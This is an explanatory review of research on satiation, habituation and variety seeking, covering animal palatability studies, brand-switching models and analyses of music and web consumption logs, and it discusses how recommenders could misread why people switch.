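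Dishabituation is easy to confuse with a response to the new stimulus itself. Students who ate plenty of cheese after a lunch of sausages had kept their appetite for cheese, but we can't tell from that whether the cheese revived their appetite for sausages. To find out, the experimenters would have had to serve sausages a third time. The chorus experiment that Redden describes comes closer to testing this, because recalling other artists restored people's enjoyment when three weeks of waiting had not. If that works like dishabituation, recovery depends on what happens during the gap as well as on its length, whereas the satiation equations account only for the length.

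Asking people for a rating every few seconds would disturb the experience, so the most detailed measurements of recovery come from animals. Mice drink in bursts of licks with short pauses between them, and the average number of licks per burst rises steadily with the sweetness of the solution. Total intake doesn't rise in the same way, because very sweet solutions fill the animal up. Researchers therefore use burst length to measure how good the drink tastes. *Memory-dependent effects on palatability in mice* concludes that overall consumption provides little information about palatability.

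Strickland, Austen and Sanderson (2018), in *A biphasic reduction in a measure of palatability following sucrose consumption*, let 12 mice drink sugar solution for one minute and then again after 5 seconds, 10 minutes or 60 minutes. After 5 seconds, the mice's bursts of licking were shorter than the first time. The bursts had recovered to their original length after 10 minutes, but were shorter again after 60 minutes, by an average of 4.4 licks.

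Strickland and colleagues had expected almost no effect at 60 minutes, so they repeated the test twice. In one repeat, each mouse had experienced only one interval, which ruled out the possibility that mice had learned when to expect sugar. In the other, they matched how long the mice had been in the chamber. The second dip appeared both times. Intake did not usually fall with it, so anyone recording only how much the mice drank would have missed it. The researchers don't know what causes the dip, but suggest either two independent processes or one process with several effects over time.

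### Mere exposure and the inverted U

Repetition can also make people like something more. In the mere exposure effect, people come to prefer images, words or music because they have met them before. Boredom eventually sets in, so liking often rises with the number of exposures and then falls, forming an upside-down U. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) describes the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's explanation, in which growing familiarity raises liking while tedium lowers it. The first process in this theory is also called habituation, although here it makes the response more positive.

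Sguerra and colleagues at the streaming company Deezer looked for the curve in two months of listening logs. They studied 124 songs from seven new albums and the 125,000 users who had been exposed to at least one of these songs 40 times. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest. The chance of such a play rose over the early exposures, peaked at about the twelfth and then declined. For 360 songs from classic rock albums, which most listeners probably knew already, it only declined.

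With the published coefficients, the fitted chance rises only slightly, from 78.9% at the second exposure to 79.5% at the peak, then falls to about 75% at the fortieth, although the fitted curve doesn't match the shape of the data exactly. People who encounter a new song 40 times in two months are mostly fans of the artist, so their interest starts high. The peak also differed between songs, even among four tracks on the same Adele album.

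Evidence that liking for music follows an inverted U is mixed. Sguerra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles that found an inverted U overall, but for sounds, liking fell first and rose later. They also cite a review in which 50 of 57 music studies were compatible with the inverted U. However, studies showing only the rising or only the falling part of the curve were counted as compatible, so almost any steady trend would have qualified.

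If early exposures do raise liking, unfamiliarity becomes a third possible reason for a skip, alongside satiation and dislike. Resting the song helps with satiation but not with unfamiliarity, which takes more plays to overcome. In the equations, base value b would have to rise over the first exposures instead of staying constant. The number of earlier plays gives some evidence of the cause, since a skip on the second play is more likely to reflect unfamiliarity than a skip on the fortieth.

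### Fullness and learned aversion in animals

Animal researchers can lower the value of a food in two ways that resemble satiation and dislike. They can feed an animal until it is full, or make it ill after it tastes the food, usually with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Either way, the animal eats less. To look for differences between the two, researchers put a little of the food directly into a rat's mouth and film its face. Rats respond to sugar by sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitter quinine by gaping and shaking their heads. An account in *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, describes how rats that had learned to link sugar with lithium chloride reacted to the sugar exactly as they did to quinine.

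Fullness had a different effect in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety* (Berridge, 1991). Rats that had eaten cereal for an hour, or had received milk through a stomach tube, made fewer positive reactions to sweet tastes than usual. Their aversive reactions did not increase, even to a mixture of sugar and quinine that already provoked some. In a second experiment, Berridge pumped milk or sugar solution into the mouths of 11 rats until they rejected it twice in quick succession. They took in about 30 ml, which Berridge compares to a person drinking seven litres. The rats showed sensory-specific satiety, as their positive reactions to sugar fell further after sugar than after milk. Aversive reactions again did not rise.

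Berridge concludes that fullness takes away pleasure without adding disgust, and that the two are different in kind. However, the procedure counted both active and passive rejection, so some rats may have gaped or shaken their heads as they rejected the last of the liquid. The tests that showed no increase in aversion came a minute later, with a fresh infusion.

Other researchers did find aversive reactions in full rats. In *Facial consummatory responses in rats support the ponderostat hypothesis* (1991), rats tasted a drop of sugar solution every five minutes for an hour. They reacted positively until the experimenters put a concentrated glucose solution into their stomachs, and aversively afterwards. When the same rats had fasted to about 14% below their normal weight, the glucose no longer had this effect. The effect returned once they regained the weight.

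Berridge had two objections to a similar report from 1990. Its researchers counted passive dripping from the mouth as a sign of aversion, although liquid drips even from an anaesthetized rat's mouth. A load of glucose in the stomach might also cause aversion by making a rat feel ill instead of full. Illness is plausible in the 1991 experiment too, because the solution was about 60% glucose (weight per volume). But the lean rats showed no aversion, though the same load should have made them at least as ill. This counts against illness as the explanation, unless hunger masked its effect.

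Later work on rats fits Berridge's view better. *Oromotor and somatic taste reactivity during sucrose meals reveals internal state* compared rats that had gastric bypass surgery with rats that had a sham operation. As both groups approached fullness, their positive reactions declined and their aversive ones stayed low. Marked aversion appeared only after the meal, and only in the bypass rats. The timing of such tests matters, however. *Taste reactivity in satiated, ready to eat and starved rats* states that reactions to a taste change from one minute to the next during access to food.

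Animals that consume the same amount of something can react differently to its taste. In *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019) let rats drink saccharin and then infused their guts with lithium chloride, lactose (which adult rats can't digest) or harmless salt water. After several rounds, nearly all the rats in the lactose and high-dose lithium groups had learned to stop drinking saccharin. When the researchers put saccharin into the rats' mouths, the high-dose lithium rats gaped, while the lactose rats reacted much like those given salt water.

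In a second experiment, rats had to lick more and more times for each small sip. The lithium rats gave up earlier than the salt-water rats, but the lactose rats did not give up significantly earlier. Schier and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two people who eat shrimp for the first time. One gets food poisoning and the other breaks out in hives. Both avoid shrimp afterward, but only the one who got food poisoning comes to find the taste disgusting.

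Neither group in this comparison was avoiding saccharin because it was full. Dolensek, Gehrlach and colleagues (2020) come closer to comparing satiation with aversion in *Facial expressions of emotion states and their neuronal correlates in mice*, which used software to classify the faces of mice from video. Mice that had drunk their fill showed weaker expressions of pleasure at sugar water than thirsty mice did, and mice that had learned to link sugar water with lithium chloride showed disgust. But each test used only five mice, the researchers did not match how much the animals would drink, and they did not report whether disgust also changed in the mice that were no longer thirsty. None of these experiments compares a full animal with an averse one when both drink equally little. The evidence suggests that the two would look different, provided the aversion came from strong nausea.

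Gaping is good evidence of aversion, but an animal that avoids a food without gaping is not necessarily just full, even if its face looks neutral or pleased. The lactose rats avoided saccharin for a lasting reason and showed no disgust. The same was true of five rats given an intermediate dose of lithium. They stopped drinking within about three trials without showing disgust, although their positive reactions fell by about 14%.

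Skips and purchases are more like intake than like facial reactions, so they are likely to miss the same distinctions. More detailed records of behaviour might help. In *Licking microstructure behavior classifies a spectrum of emotional states in mice*, Salalha, Holzman and colleagues (2025) used the timing of individual licks to distinguish learned from innate aversion, which they could not do from total consumption. A single rating from "very unpleasant" to "very pleasant" also cannot distinguish lost pleasure from added disgust, and Berridge suggests that people may not be able to tell the two apart in their own experience.

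### Recovery times and the satiation equations

The ratings from the students' lunches give a rough estimate of how quickly liking for a food recovers. The drop in liking for the eaten food shrank from 0.97 to 0.83 in 18 minutes. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve about every 80 minutes and practically disappear by the next morning. The estimate is very uncertain because the standard errors of the two figures are 0.12 and 0.15. *The time course of sensory specific satiety* found some recovery within an hour only for the food that participants liked best.

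A rate like this can't explain the refugees' ratings. If satiation halves every 80 minutes, or even every eight hours, two days of the same meals produce almost as much of it as six months do. The newcomers and the long-stay men should then have rated the regular foods about equally, but their ratings were a full point apart. One way to fix the equations is to give each item two levels of satiation, which both follow the earlier rule but fade at different rates:

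v(t) = b − k₁ × s₁(t) − k₂ × s₂(t)

Here s₁ fades within hours and s₂ over weeks. Suppose a man eats the regular foods every day, s₂ keeps 98% of its level from one day to the next, and each unit of s₂ lowers his liking rating by 0.02 points. Then s₂ lowers his rating by 0.04 after two days and by 0.95 after 5.6 months, the average stay of the long-stay group. The actual gaps between market and regular foods were −0.02 and 1.03.

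Wear-out, a permanent fall in base value, fits just as well. At 0.006 points a day, the loss would be 0.01 points after two days and 1.01 after 5.6 months. The two explanations differ only in what would happen after a rest. After a month on other food, the man would regain about 0.4 points if the cause was slow satiation and nothing if it was wear-out.

Recovery times vary even more for songs. Suppose 80% of a listener's satiation remains from one play to the next when a song repeats without a gap, so satiation rises towards 4. To keep satiation below 0.5, where the decline would be hard to notice, a one-minute gap between plays would have to remove nearly 60% of it. At that rate, less than a thousandth would be left after ten minutes. Yet the listeners in the chorus experiment had barely recovered after three weeks. The experiments differed in more than the gap, but no single value of g,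 the share of satiation retained at each step, comes close to fitting both.

Even with two rates, the equation above cannot reproduce the results from the mice. Both kinds of satiation can only fade during a rest, so current value can only rise, whereas the mice's liking for sugar recovered by 10 minutes and was lower again at 60. A model of that pattern needs a component that keeps building up after the exposure ends. It is unknown whether people show anything similar with songs or films, and testing them at only one interval could not detect it.

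The slow part of satiation is more likely than the fast part to mislead a reward learner. If a service stops playing a song for a day and the listener then likes it a little more, the service might take the new value for the base value. But at the slow rate in the refugee example, a day without the song removes only 2% of the slow satiation, and a week removes about 13%, so the service would record the remaining slow satiation as dislike.

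## Why people switch away from things they like

*A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981) opens with six days from a soft-drink diary. The drinker had Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr. Pepper on Wednesday because it was cheap, 7-Up on Thursday for a change of pace, Pepsi on Friday because she wanted a Coke but couldn't get one, and club soda on Saturday because she needed it to mix with her Scotch. A log of her drinks would show four switches, and only Thursday's could be a case of satiation.

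Laboratory experiments on satiation hold price, supply and occasion constant, but all three vary in everyday life. People also switch for personal reasons that have little to do with satiation.

### Satiation with attributes

McAlister's explanation for switches like Thursday's is that people build up stocks of attributes such as caffeine or sweetness. Each drink adds to the stocks, which then shrink through digestion or forgetting. The person has an ideal level for each stock, and a drink appeals most when it would bring the stocks to those levels. With two attributes, the value of a drink is

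V = −w₁ × (I₁ + x₁ − a₁)² − w₂ × (I₂ + x₂ − a₂)²

where I is the current stock of an attribute, x is the amount in the drink, a is the ideal stock and w is the attribute's importance. The stocks follow the same rule as s in the satiation equations, except that each drink adds x instead of 1. McAlister assumed that they halve every day.

In a simplified example, McAlister gives Coke 9 units of caffeine and Dr. Pepper 7. Suppose caffeine is the only attribute that matters, with w = 1 and an ideal stock of 10. For someone who has had no caffeine lately, Coke is worth −1, Dr. Pepper −9 and drinking nothing −100, so Coke beats nothing by 99 and Dr. Pepper beats nothing by 91. The day after a Coke, the person's stock is 4.5, and these leads have shrunk to 18 and 28. Dr. Pepper is now better than Coke, but it has lost more than two thirds of its lead over nothing, even though the person hasn't drunk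 any Dr. Pepper. If a caffeine-free drink always beats nothing by 50, for reasons unrelated to caffeine, the person will prefer it to both that day.

Expanding the square gives a drink's lead over nothing, for one attribute, as

w × x × (2a − x) − 2 × w × x × I

This has the same form as v = b − k × s, a base value minus a term proportional to the stock. Having one item therefore lowers the value of another in proportion to the product of their attribute amounts, weighted by w and summed over attributes. Apart from the weights, this is the inner product that many recommenders already use to predict ratings. A designer could use it to estimate how much a listener who tires of one song will also tire of others, provided the model's features are the ones that people tire of.

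McAlister also described an early version of the fixed-value error. An analyst who ignores the stocks gets the importance weights right but underestimates each ideal by the size of the stock at the time. The day after a Coke, the person in the example would appear to have a caffeine ideal of 5.5 instead of 10. If the analyst instead asks people what they prefer in general, the error equals their average stock. That error is stable, so a second survey would seem to confirm the first. It can also lead the analyst to recommend a moderately sweet drink to someone who alternates between very sweet and unsweetened ones and never chooses one in between.

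To test the model, McAlister had 36 business students report what they drank and rank ten soft drinks twice a week for 81 days. The model, fitted to the first 50 days, predicted choices in the last 30 better than two models that treated each choice as independent of earlier ones. The comparison somewhat favored the satiation model, because it used between 5 and 11 rankings per student while each rival used only one. But McAlister had picked the daily halving arbitrarily, which probably made the satiation model's predictions worse. *Satiation and switching* (Sarigöllü, 1998) later provided the first method for estimating the rate from purchases.

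A model without satiation can predict choices well even when satiation influences them. *Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* simulated purchases with McAlister's satiation model and compared it with six simpler models of random brand choice. The simpler models predicted the simulated purchases better than McAlister's model did, partly because they were easier to estimate. A fixed-value learner could likewise predict the purchases in a log well and still be wrong about why people switch.

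### True and derived variety seeking

In *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, van Trijp (1995) uses the term "variety seeking" only for switches that people make because they value the change itself. Only Thursday's switch in the diary fits this definition. Van Trijp calls the others derived varied behaviour, because the drinker wanted a low price, an available drink or a mixer.

Van Trijp traces true variety seeking to boredom with an item, satiation with its attributes, or curiosity about something else. Boredom and attribute satiation both lower the item's current value, so both count as satiation here. Curiosity raises the value of the alternative. Under the logit rule, a listener who is curious about a new song can switch away from an old one exactly as often as a listener who is tired of the old one.

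After people switch, satiation with the old option fades with time away from it, while curiosity about the new one ends once they have tried it. Van Trijp warns that customers who try a product out of curiosity are hard to keep.

Most purchase logs don't record why people switch brands, but van Trijp used a large consumer panel that did. True variety seeking was more common, relative to both repeat purchases and derived switches, for products that people cared little about, felt little brand loyalty toward and bought largely for pleasure. People who scored high on a questionnaire about wanting variety in food also switched for variety more often. These results assume that people knew why they switched, which is a stronger assumption than that they knew what they bought.

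The likely cause of a switch also depends on how similar the alternatives are. Brands of coffee taste much alike, so someone tired of the taste of coffee gains little by changing brands. Van Trijp expects boredom and curiosity to explain most variety seeking among coffee brands, whereas attribute satiation can also play a part in switches between flavours of yogurt.

### Models of brand switching

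Marketing researchers who have only purchase records often let the last purchase change the probabilities of the next one. McAlister cites a 1972 experiment on soft drinks in which people chose their stated favourite only about half the time, although the researchers had controlled for price and circumstances. One of those researchers, Frank Bass, put the switching down to chance. Feinberg, McAlister and Kahn (1992), in *Market Share Response When Consumers Seek Variety*, instead discount whatever features a brand shares with the last one bought:

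P(j after i) = (πⱼ − V × Sᵢⱼ) / (1 − V × Sᵢ)

Here πⱼ is the chance of buying brand j if the last purchase has no effect, and Sᵢⱼ is the value of the features that brands i and j share. A brand shares all its features with itself, so Sᵢᵢ = πᵢ. Sᵢ is the sum of Sᵢⱼ over all brands, including i. V runs from 0, for someone unaffected by the last purchase, to 1, for someone who places no value on features they have just had.

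Suppose a shopper's usual chances are 50% for Coke, 30% for Pepsi and 20% for 7-Up. Coke and Pepsi share features worth 0.2, 7-Up shares nothing with either, and V is 0.5. After a Coke, the chances become 38% for Coke, 31% for Pepsi and 31% for 7-Up. Pepsi barely gains because it shares much of what the shopper is avoiding in Coke.

Buying a product can also make a person more likely to buy it again, an effect called inertia or habit. Feinberg and colleagues don't allow V to be negative, but a value of −0.5 in their formula would raise the chance of a second Coke from 50% to 56%.

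A positive V can have causes other than satiation. If a shop discounts Coke and Pepsi in alternate weeks, a customer who always buys the cheaper one will appear to seek variety. Van Trijp argues more generally that many estimates from brand-switching models separate variation from repetition without explaining the variation. Discounts can also hide satiation. *Positioning and Pricing in a Variety Seeking Market* analyses firms whose customers will pay less for whatever they bought last time. It finds that the firms lower their prices in the second period to keep those customers from switching, so the customers would look loyal in the resulting log.

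Feinberg and colleagues' formula also leaves out the time between purchases, so if the last purchase was a Coke, it counts the same whether it was bought yesterday or a month ago. *Variety seeking, purchase timing, and the ‘lightning bolt’ brand choice model* makes the effect of the last purchase depend on the time between purchases. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* lets the desire for variety differ between people and from one purchase to the next.

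In some recent theory, an option's value depends on the whole history of choices but not on their order. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) separates an option's intrinsic value from the effect of how often the person has chosen it, much like the distinction between base value and current value. It assumes that neither reordering past choices nor repeating the whole history has any effect, and proves that an option's value can then depend on the past only through the share of choices that went to each option.

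These assumptions rule out recovery from satiation. Suppose a listener plays song A three times and song B three times. A's share of the plays is one half whichever song came first. But with g = 0.5 in the satiation equations, A's satiation at the next step is 0.11 if A came first and 0.88 if B did. A learner that keeps only play counts would therefore miss how much A's satiation had faded while B was playing.

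### Choosing more variety than one wants

People who choose several things in advance often plan for satiation that doesn't happen. In Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), some participants chose snacks for three separate days all at once, while others chose each day's snack on that day. Of those who chose in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day.

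Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the experiment with 378 students, who received a snack in class once a week for three weeks. The options included Snickers bars, Oreos and peanuts. In the basic version, 25 of the 56 students who chose in advance picked three different snacks, but only 3 of the 41 who chose week by week did.

Choosing more variety would make sense if people were hedging because they weren't sure what they would like, or if they wanted to learn about the options. To test these explanations, Read and Loewenstein gave some students a taste of every snack just before or just after they chose in advance, and found no significant effect on variety. This is fairly good evidence against a desire to learn. It is weaker evidence against hedging, because most students probably already knew what a Snickers bar tasted like, and tasting the snacks couldn't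 reduce their uncertainty about their mood in two weeks' time.

Students who chose week by week picked an average of 1.66 different snacks when reminded of their earlier choices and 1.61 without reminders. The difference is small, so losing track of what they had eaten probably doesn't explain why they didn't choose more variety.

The order of the choices suggests that students were trying to avoid satiation. Of those who chose in advance and picked two kinds of snack, 65% put the one they had picked only once in the middle week, so that they would never have the same snack two weeks in a row. Among those choosing week by week, 28% did so, close to the third expected by chance. Many of those who chose in advance later regretted the variety. Read and Loewenstein asked 84 of them in later weeks whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 37 who said yes at least once, 31 changed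 toward less variety, even though random changes would mostly have increased it.

Read and Loewenstein argue that people mentally shorten the gaps between occasions. In a test with hypothetical choices, students planning snacks for three consecutive weeks chose an average of 1.90 kinds if they had already planned for three consecutive days, and 2.17 if they planned the weeks first. In a follow-up with real snacks, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

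Music experiments by Galak and colleagues support this account. Seventy students each filled a ten-track playlist from nine pieces of classical music. With two-minute gaps between tracks, students who chose all ten tracks in advance picked a larger number of different pieces than students who chose one at a time, and enjoyed the music less. Without gaps, neither difference appeared. People seem to forecast satiation reasonably well for back-to-back listening, but apply the same forecast when there are breaks.

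On Halloween in 1993, Read and Loewenstein offered trick-or-treaters Three Musketeers and Milky Way bars at two neighbouring houses. All 13 children who took two bars at one house took one of each. Of the 25 who took one bar at each house, only 12 ended up with one of each. Neither shortened gaps nor satiation can explain the difference, because the choices at the two houses were less than a minute apart and the children had no chance to eat anything in between. Read and Loewenstein conclude that people diversify within whatever they see as a single choice.

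Shopping data show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, Simonson and Winer (1992) found in supermarket scanner records that people who bought more yogurt on one trip were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy. A learner fitted to weekly grocery orders or to playlists made in advance would therefore learn people's forecasts of satiation as well as their tastes. Those forecasts overstate satiation when consumption is spread out, so the learner would underestimate how quickly people recover and hold favourites back for too long.

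### Choosing things one enjoys less

Bad forecasts matter less when people choose one item at a time for immediate use, but Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people still switched to other options when they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. In one experiment, 59 people rated 12 popular songs and then made 20 choices, listening to each chosen song and rating it again. They chose from three songs in ten of the choices and from six in the other ten.

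The researchers built the sets of six by adding three low-rated songs to sets like the smaller ones, and didn't expect anyone to choose the added songs. But Brown and Feinberg (2004) analyse the same data in a working paper, *A Variety of Effects*, and report that people chose their favourite 49.9% of the time from three songs and only 35.3% from six. Under the logit rule, any added option takes some share from the rest, but the three low-rated songs together would have to take about 29% of the choices to reduce the favourite's share this much.

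Ratner and colleagues found no sign that the listeners had tired of their top-ranked songs. The researchers had found clear satiation in another experiment, in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. In the choice experiment, though, listeners could switch songs before they tired of one.

Brown and Feinberg found satiation in the choice experiment after correcting for people rating only the songs they had picked. Each earlier play lowered a song's rating somewhat but raised the chance that the listener would choose it again. People can therefore keep choosing a song while enjoying it less, and a learner given only the choices would infer that repetition had made the song more attractive. The rise in repeat choices may partly reflect stable tastes, since people repeatedly choose songs they like and the analysis of choices controlled only for whether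 a song was the best available.

Memory is another reason to choose less-liked songs. In three studies, Ratner and colleagues found that people looking back preferred varied sequences to sequences of only their favourites, although they had enjoyed the varied ones less at the time. A service that collects ratings at the end of a playlist could therefore learn to include songs that make the playlist less enjoyable while it plays.

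### Audiences, groupings and the time of day

People also choose variety to make a good impression. *The Impact of Private versus Public Consumption on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Ratner and Kahn, 2002) reports three experiments in which people chose more variety when others could see what they picked, and expected others to think better of them for it. So someone who plays one album at home all week might make a varied playlist for a party without being tired of the album.

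Some people seem to collect experiences for their own sake. Keinan and Kivetz (2010) propose that a wish to use time productively leads consumers to seek out unusual activities and build an "experiential CV". Someone who never returns to a restaurant they loved may only have wanted to experience it once. A break would not restore that person's wish to go back, even though they remember the meal fondly.

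How a menu groups its options also affects switching. Fox and colleagues (2005) found that people spread their choices across whatever groups they perceive, so changing the groups changes the choices. The effect was weaker in people with strong preferences. If a music app sorted the same songs by decade instead of genre, some listeners would probably switch between different songs, even though they were no more or less tired of any of them.

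How much variety people seek also changes over the day. Gullo and colleagues (2019) link this change to the daily rhythm of arousal, which they measured by body temperature. Satiation with a song can build up over a day of listening too, so researchers who leave the time of day out of a model could mistake one effect for the other.

### Reading every switch as satiation

A learner that allows for satiation can avoid the error of assuming that an option's value is fixed, but it makes new errors if it treats satiation as the only reason people switch. What would bring a person back depends on why they switched.

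| Why the person switched | What would bring them back |
|---|---|
| Satiation | Time without the item |
| A wrong forecast of satiation | Choosing again at the moment of consumption |
| Hedging | Knowing what they will feel like having |
| Curiosity | Having tried the alternative |
| Self-presentation | Choosing in private |
| Price, supply or occasion | The earlier price, supply or occasion |

In several of these cases, waiting before offering the item again does no good. If the drinker in McAlister's diary had found a Coke on Friday, she would have drunk it. A service that interpreted her choice of Pepsi as satiation with Coke might stop offering her Coke for a few days, even though she wanted it.

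Some switches have no lasting cause. If song A is always worth one unit more than song B and neither satiates, a listener following the logit rule still chooses B 27% of the time because of passing shocks. A learner that attributes these choices to satiation with A will rest A unnecessarily, and the listener loses one unit each time B plays instead.

The error is harder to correct when the person dislikes the item. Suppose a listener tries a song out of curiosity, dislikes it and skips it from then on. A learner that assumes satiation will stop offering the song for a while, then try it again. If the listener skips it after a month, slow recovery could still explain the skip, because at a retention rate of 98% a day, more than half of the satiation would remain. Each new offer also counts as an exposure, so the learner can attribute the next skip to added satiation.

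## What records of repeat consumption show

Consumption logs can follow the same people for months or years, which experiments on satiation rarely do, but researchers who analysed large logs reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) found that people mostly go back to what they consumed most recently, and reported no evidence of satiation. *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (Kapoor, 2014) found that music listeners get bored and later come back. *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* (Benson, Kumar and Tomkins, 2016) found that people return to a thing at longer and longer intervals before they abandon it. A model without boredom produced the same pattern, even though the lengthening intervals look like growing boredom.

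Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a repeat and over what period.

### Recency and the copying model

Anderson and colleagues used logs of location check-ins, clicks on businesses in Google Maps, clicks on Wikipedia pages and videos watched on YouTube. They tried to predict which previously consumed items a person would choose again.

To measure recency, the researchers borrowed the idea of a cache from computer memory, a small store with room for, say, three songs. A program goes through a listener's history in order and counts a hit whenever the next song is already in the cache. Otherwise it counts a miss and adds the song, removing the one that the listener will not play again for the longest time. Many hits mean that the listener tends to repeat songs soon after playing them. A listener who plays only a few songs would get many hits in any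 order, so the researchers compared each history with a shuffled copy of itself.

People's own choices showed clear recency. Two comparison datasets, the letters in Shakespeare's works and the playlists of hundreds of US radio stations, did not. The radio playlists showed the opposite, presumably because stations avoid playing a song twice in quick succession. The test can therefore detect avoidance of recent items, and people's own choices showed none overall.

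In the copying model that Anderson and colleagues built on this result, a person chooses what to repeat by copying an item from somewhere in their own history:

P(e) = (sum of w(j) over the past positions that hold item e) / (sum of w(j) over all past positions)

Here w(j) is the weight of the position j steps back. Suppose a listener has played A, B, A and C, in that order, and the weights from the latest play back are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. C gets a weight of 1, A gets 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, and B gets 0.33. The next repeat then has a 48% chance of being C, a 36% chance of being A and a 16% chance of being B.

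The researchers learned a separate weight for each position. The weights were highest for the latest position and fell from there, following a power law with an exponential cutoff, although the model could have represented satiation with low weights for the latest positions. They also checked whether the weights add up. If people tired of something they had consumed several times lately, they should choose it less often than the sum of the weights predicts, but the deviations were very small. This check isn't conclusive, because people who consume something several times in a short period probably also like it more, which would hide some satiation.

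A second version of the model multiplies each item's weight by a learned quality score. This version always predicted best, but recency alone came close and did better than quality alone. The quality scores also differed a lot from popularity, which is how often an item occurs in the log. Kendall's tau (the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders) was 0.44 between the two, so, ignoring ties, the rankings disagreed about 28% of pairs.

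Using popularity as the quality score made predictions worse than using no score at all, which suggests that a reward learner can go wrong by treating the number of plays as a measure of value. In the copying model, each play of a song makes further plays of it more likely, so one of two equally good songs can be played far more often just because the listener played it first.

One slide from the researchers' conference talk reads "no evidence of satiation in our data" but gives no details of the test.

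### Hazard rates and the two-state boredom model

A hazard rate is the chance that something happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Kapoor used two hazard rates to study a year of listening by each of 957 users of the music website Last.fm. Kapoor removed tracks that seemed to have started automatically, then identified the artist each user played most each day. The exit rate is the chance that a user moves on from an artist after a given time with that artist, and the entry rate is the chance that a user comes back after a given time away.

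If satiation drives these choices, people should become more likely to leave an artist the longer they have stayed, and more likely to return the longer they have been away. If people stick to what they have played lately, both probabilities should fall with time.

Kapoor compared real users with simulated ones, such as some who picked artists at random according to their average tastes. Real users were less likely than these random users to leave an artist, but the difference began to shrink after a while. Once they had left, real users were more likely to return very soon and less likely to return after a medium absence. The difference shrank again for long absences. Kapoor concludes that people first stick with an artist, then get bored, and later recover their interest.

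Another comparison supports this reading. Users whose previous return to an artist had been quick were more likely to make another very quick return, but less likely to come back after a longer absence. This makes sense if a quick return indicates heavy recent exposure. Simulated users whose next artist depended only on the current one showed almost no such difference.

However, Kapoor's main evidence is the difference between real and simulated rates, which can grow because the simulated rate falls. This is a particular problem for one comparison, in which the simulated users favoured recently played artists and so became less likely to leave an artist the longer they stayed with it.

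Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015) went on to model boredom with individual songs in *Just in Time Recommendations*, which also forms part of Kapoor's thesis. They assume that a listener is always in one of two hidden states towards each familiar song. In the sensitization state the listener plays the song often, and in the boredom state rarely. The log shows only the gaps between plays, which the researchers count in listening sessions.

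The model infers the listener's state from the gaps between plays of a song, which tend to be shorter in the sensitization state than in the boredom state. Suppose the model's current estimate is an 80% chance of sensitization and a 20% chance of boredom, and that 5% of gaps last longer than ten sessions in the sensitization state, compared with 50% in the boredom state. If ten sessions pass without the song, the weight of sensitization is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the weight of boredom is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The chance of boredom therefore rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71%.

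The model also learns how long each state tends to last. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state is the same however long the person has been in it. Kapoor and colleagues use a hidden semi-Markov model, in which this chance can change the longer the person stays. To predict the next gap, the model averages the expected gaps in the two states, weighted by how likely each state is.

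Listeners had played more than 90% of their songs fewer than ten times, which is too little data to fit a separate model for each listener-song pair. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs into 25 groups by how often the listener played the song and fitted one model per group. They used three months of logs for training and a fourth month for testing.

In Kapoor's results, the model predicted the gap before a return better than two alternatives did, but not precisely. Its typical error in the logarithm of the gap was 0.98, compared with 1.07 for an ordinary hidden Markov model and 1.19 for a model in which plays arrive at a constant rate. If these are natural logarithms, an error of 0.98 means that a typical prediction is too long or too short by a factor of about 2.7.

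The researchers also used the model to recommend ten familiar songs for each session. Users played 16.4% of the recommended songs in that session, compared with 13.3% for the best competing method, which was based on recent plays. The model's relative advantage was larger for songs that it placed in the boredom state but that the user was about to play again (5.1% compared with 2.2%). These songs made up about 77% of the familiar songs that users played, so a system based on recency would miss many repeat plays.

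These results show that listening comes in phases, but the name "boredom" is an interpretation. In the fitted model, the chance of leaving either state rises with the time spent in it, as it would under satiation. In the boredom state, the chance of playing the song again also rises at first during an absence, but it has to start low because the model puts long gaps in that state, so few of its gaps are short. Someone who plays a song only at the gym and trains every other month would produce similar phases without tiring of it.

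### Growing gaps before abandonment

Benson and colleagues found that few items stay in a person's history for long, and that the gaps between the last few times a person consumes an item tend to grow. In a talk that covers this work, *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*, Tomkins (2017) adds that the gaps grow both in clock time and in the number of other items consumed in between.

*Modeling User Consumption Sequences* reports that its model reproduces both the short lifetimes and the growing gaps without building in boredom, the obvious explanation, or any limit on how long an item lasts. One part of the model determines when the person consumes something, and another determines whether it is new or a repeat. For repeats, the person copies from their history as in the earlier model, but the weights now also depend on the clock time since each earlier consumption.

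The gaps grow because the researchers look back from the point of abandonment. Suppose, for example, that every gap between plays of a song is either short or long. After a short gap, when the song is fresh in the listener's history, there is an 80% chance that the next gap is short, a 10% chance that it is long, and a 10% chance that the listener never plays the song again. After a long gap, or after the first play, these chances are 30%, 30% and 40%. The chances don't depend on how often the listener has played the song, so nobody in this example gets bored.

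Among abandoned songs, 18% of third-last gaps between plays are long, rising to 27% of second-last gaps and 55% of last gaps. A long gap makes the next play more likely to be the last, so long gaps are overrepresented at the end.

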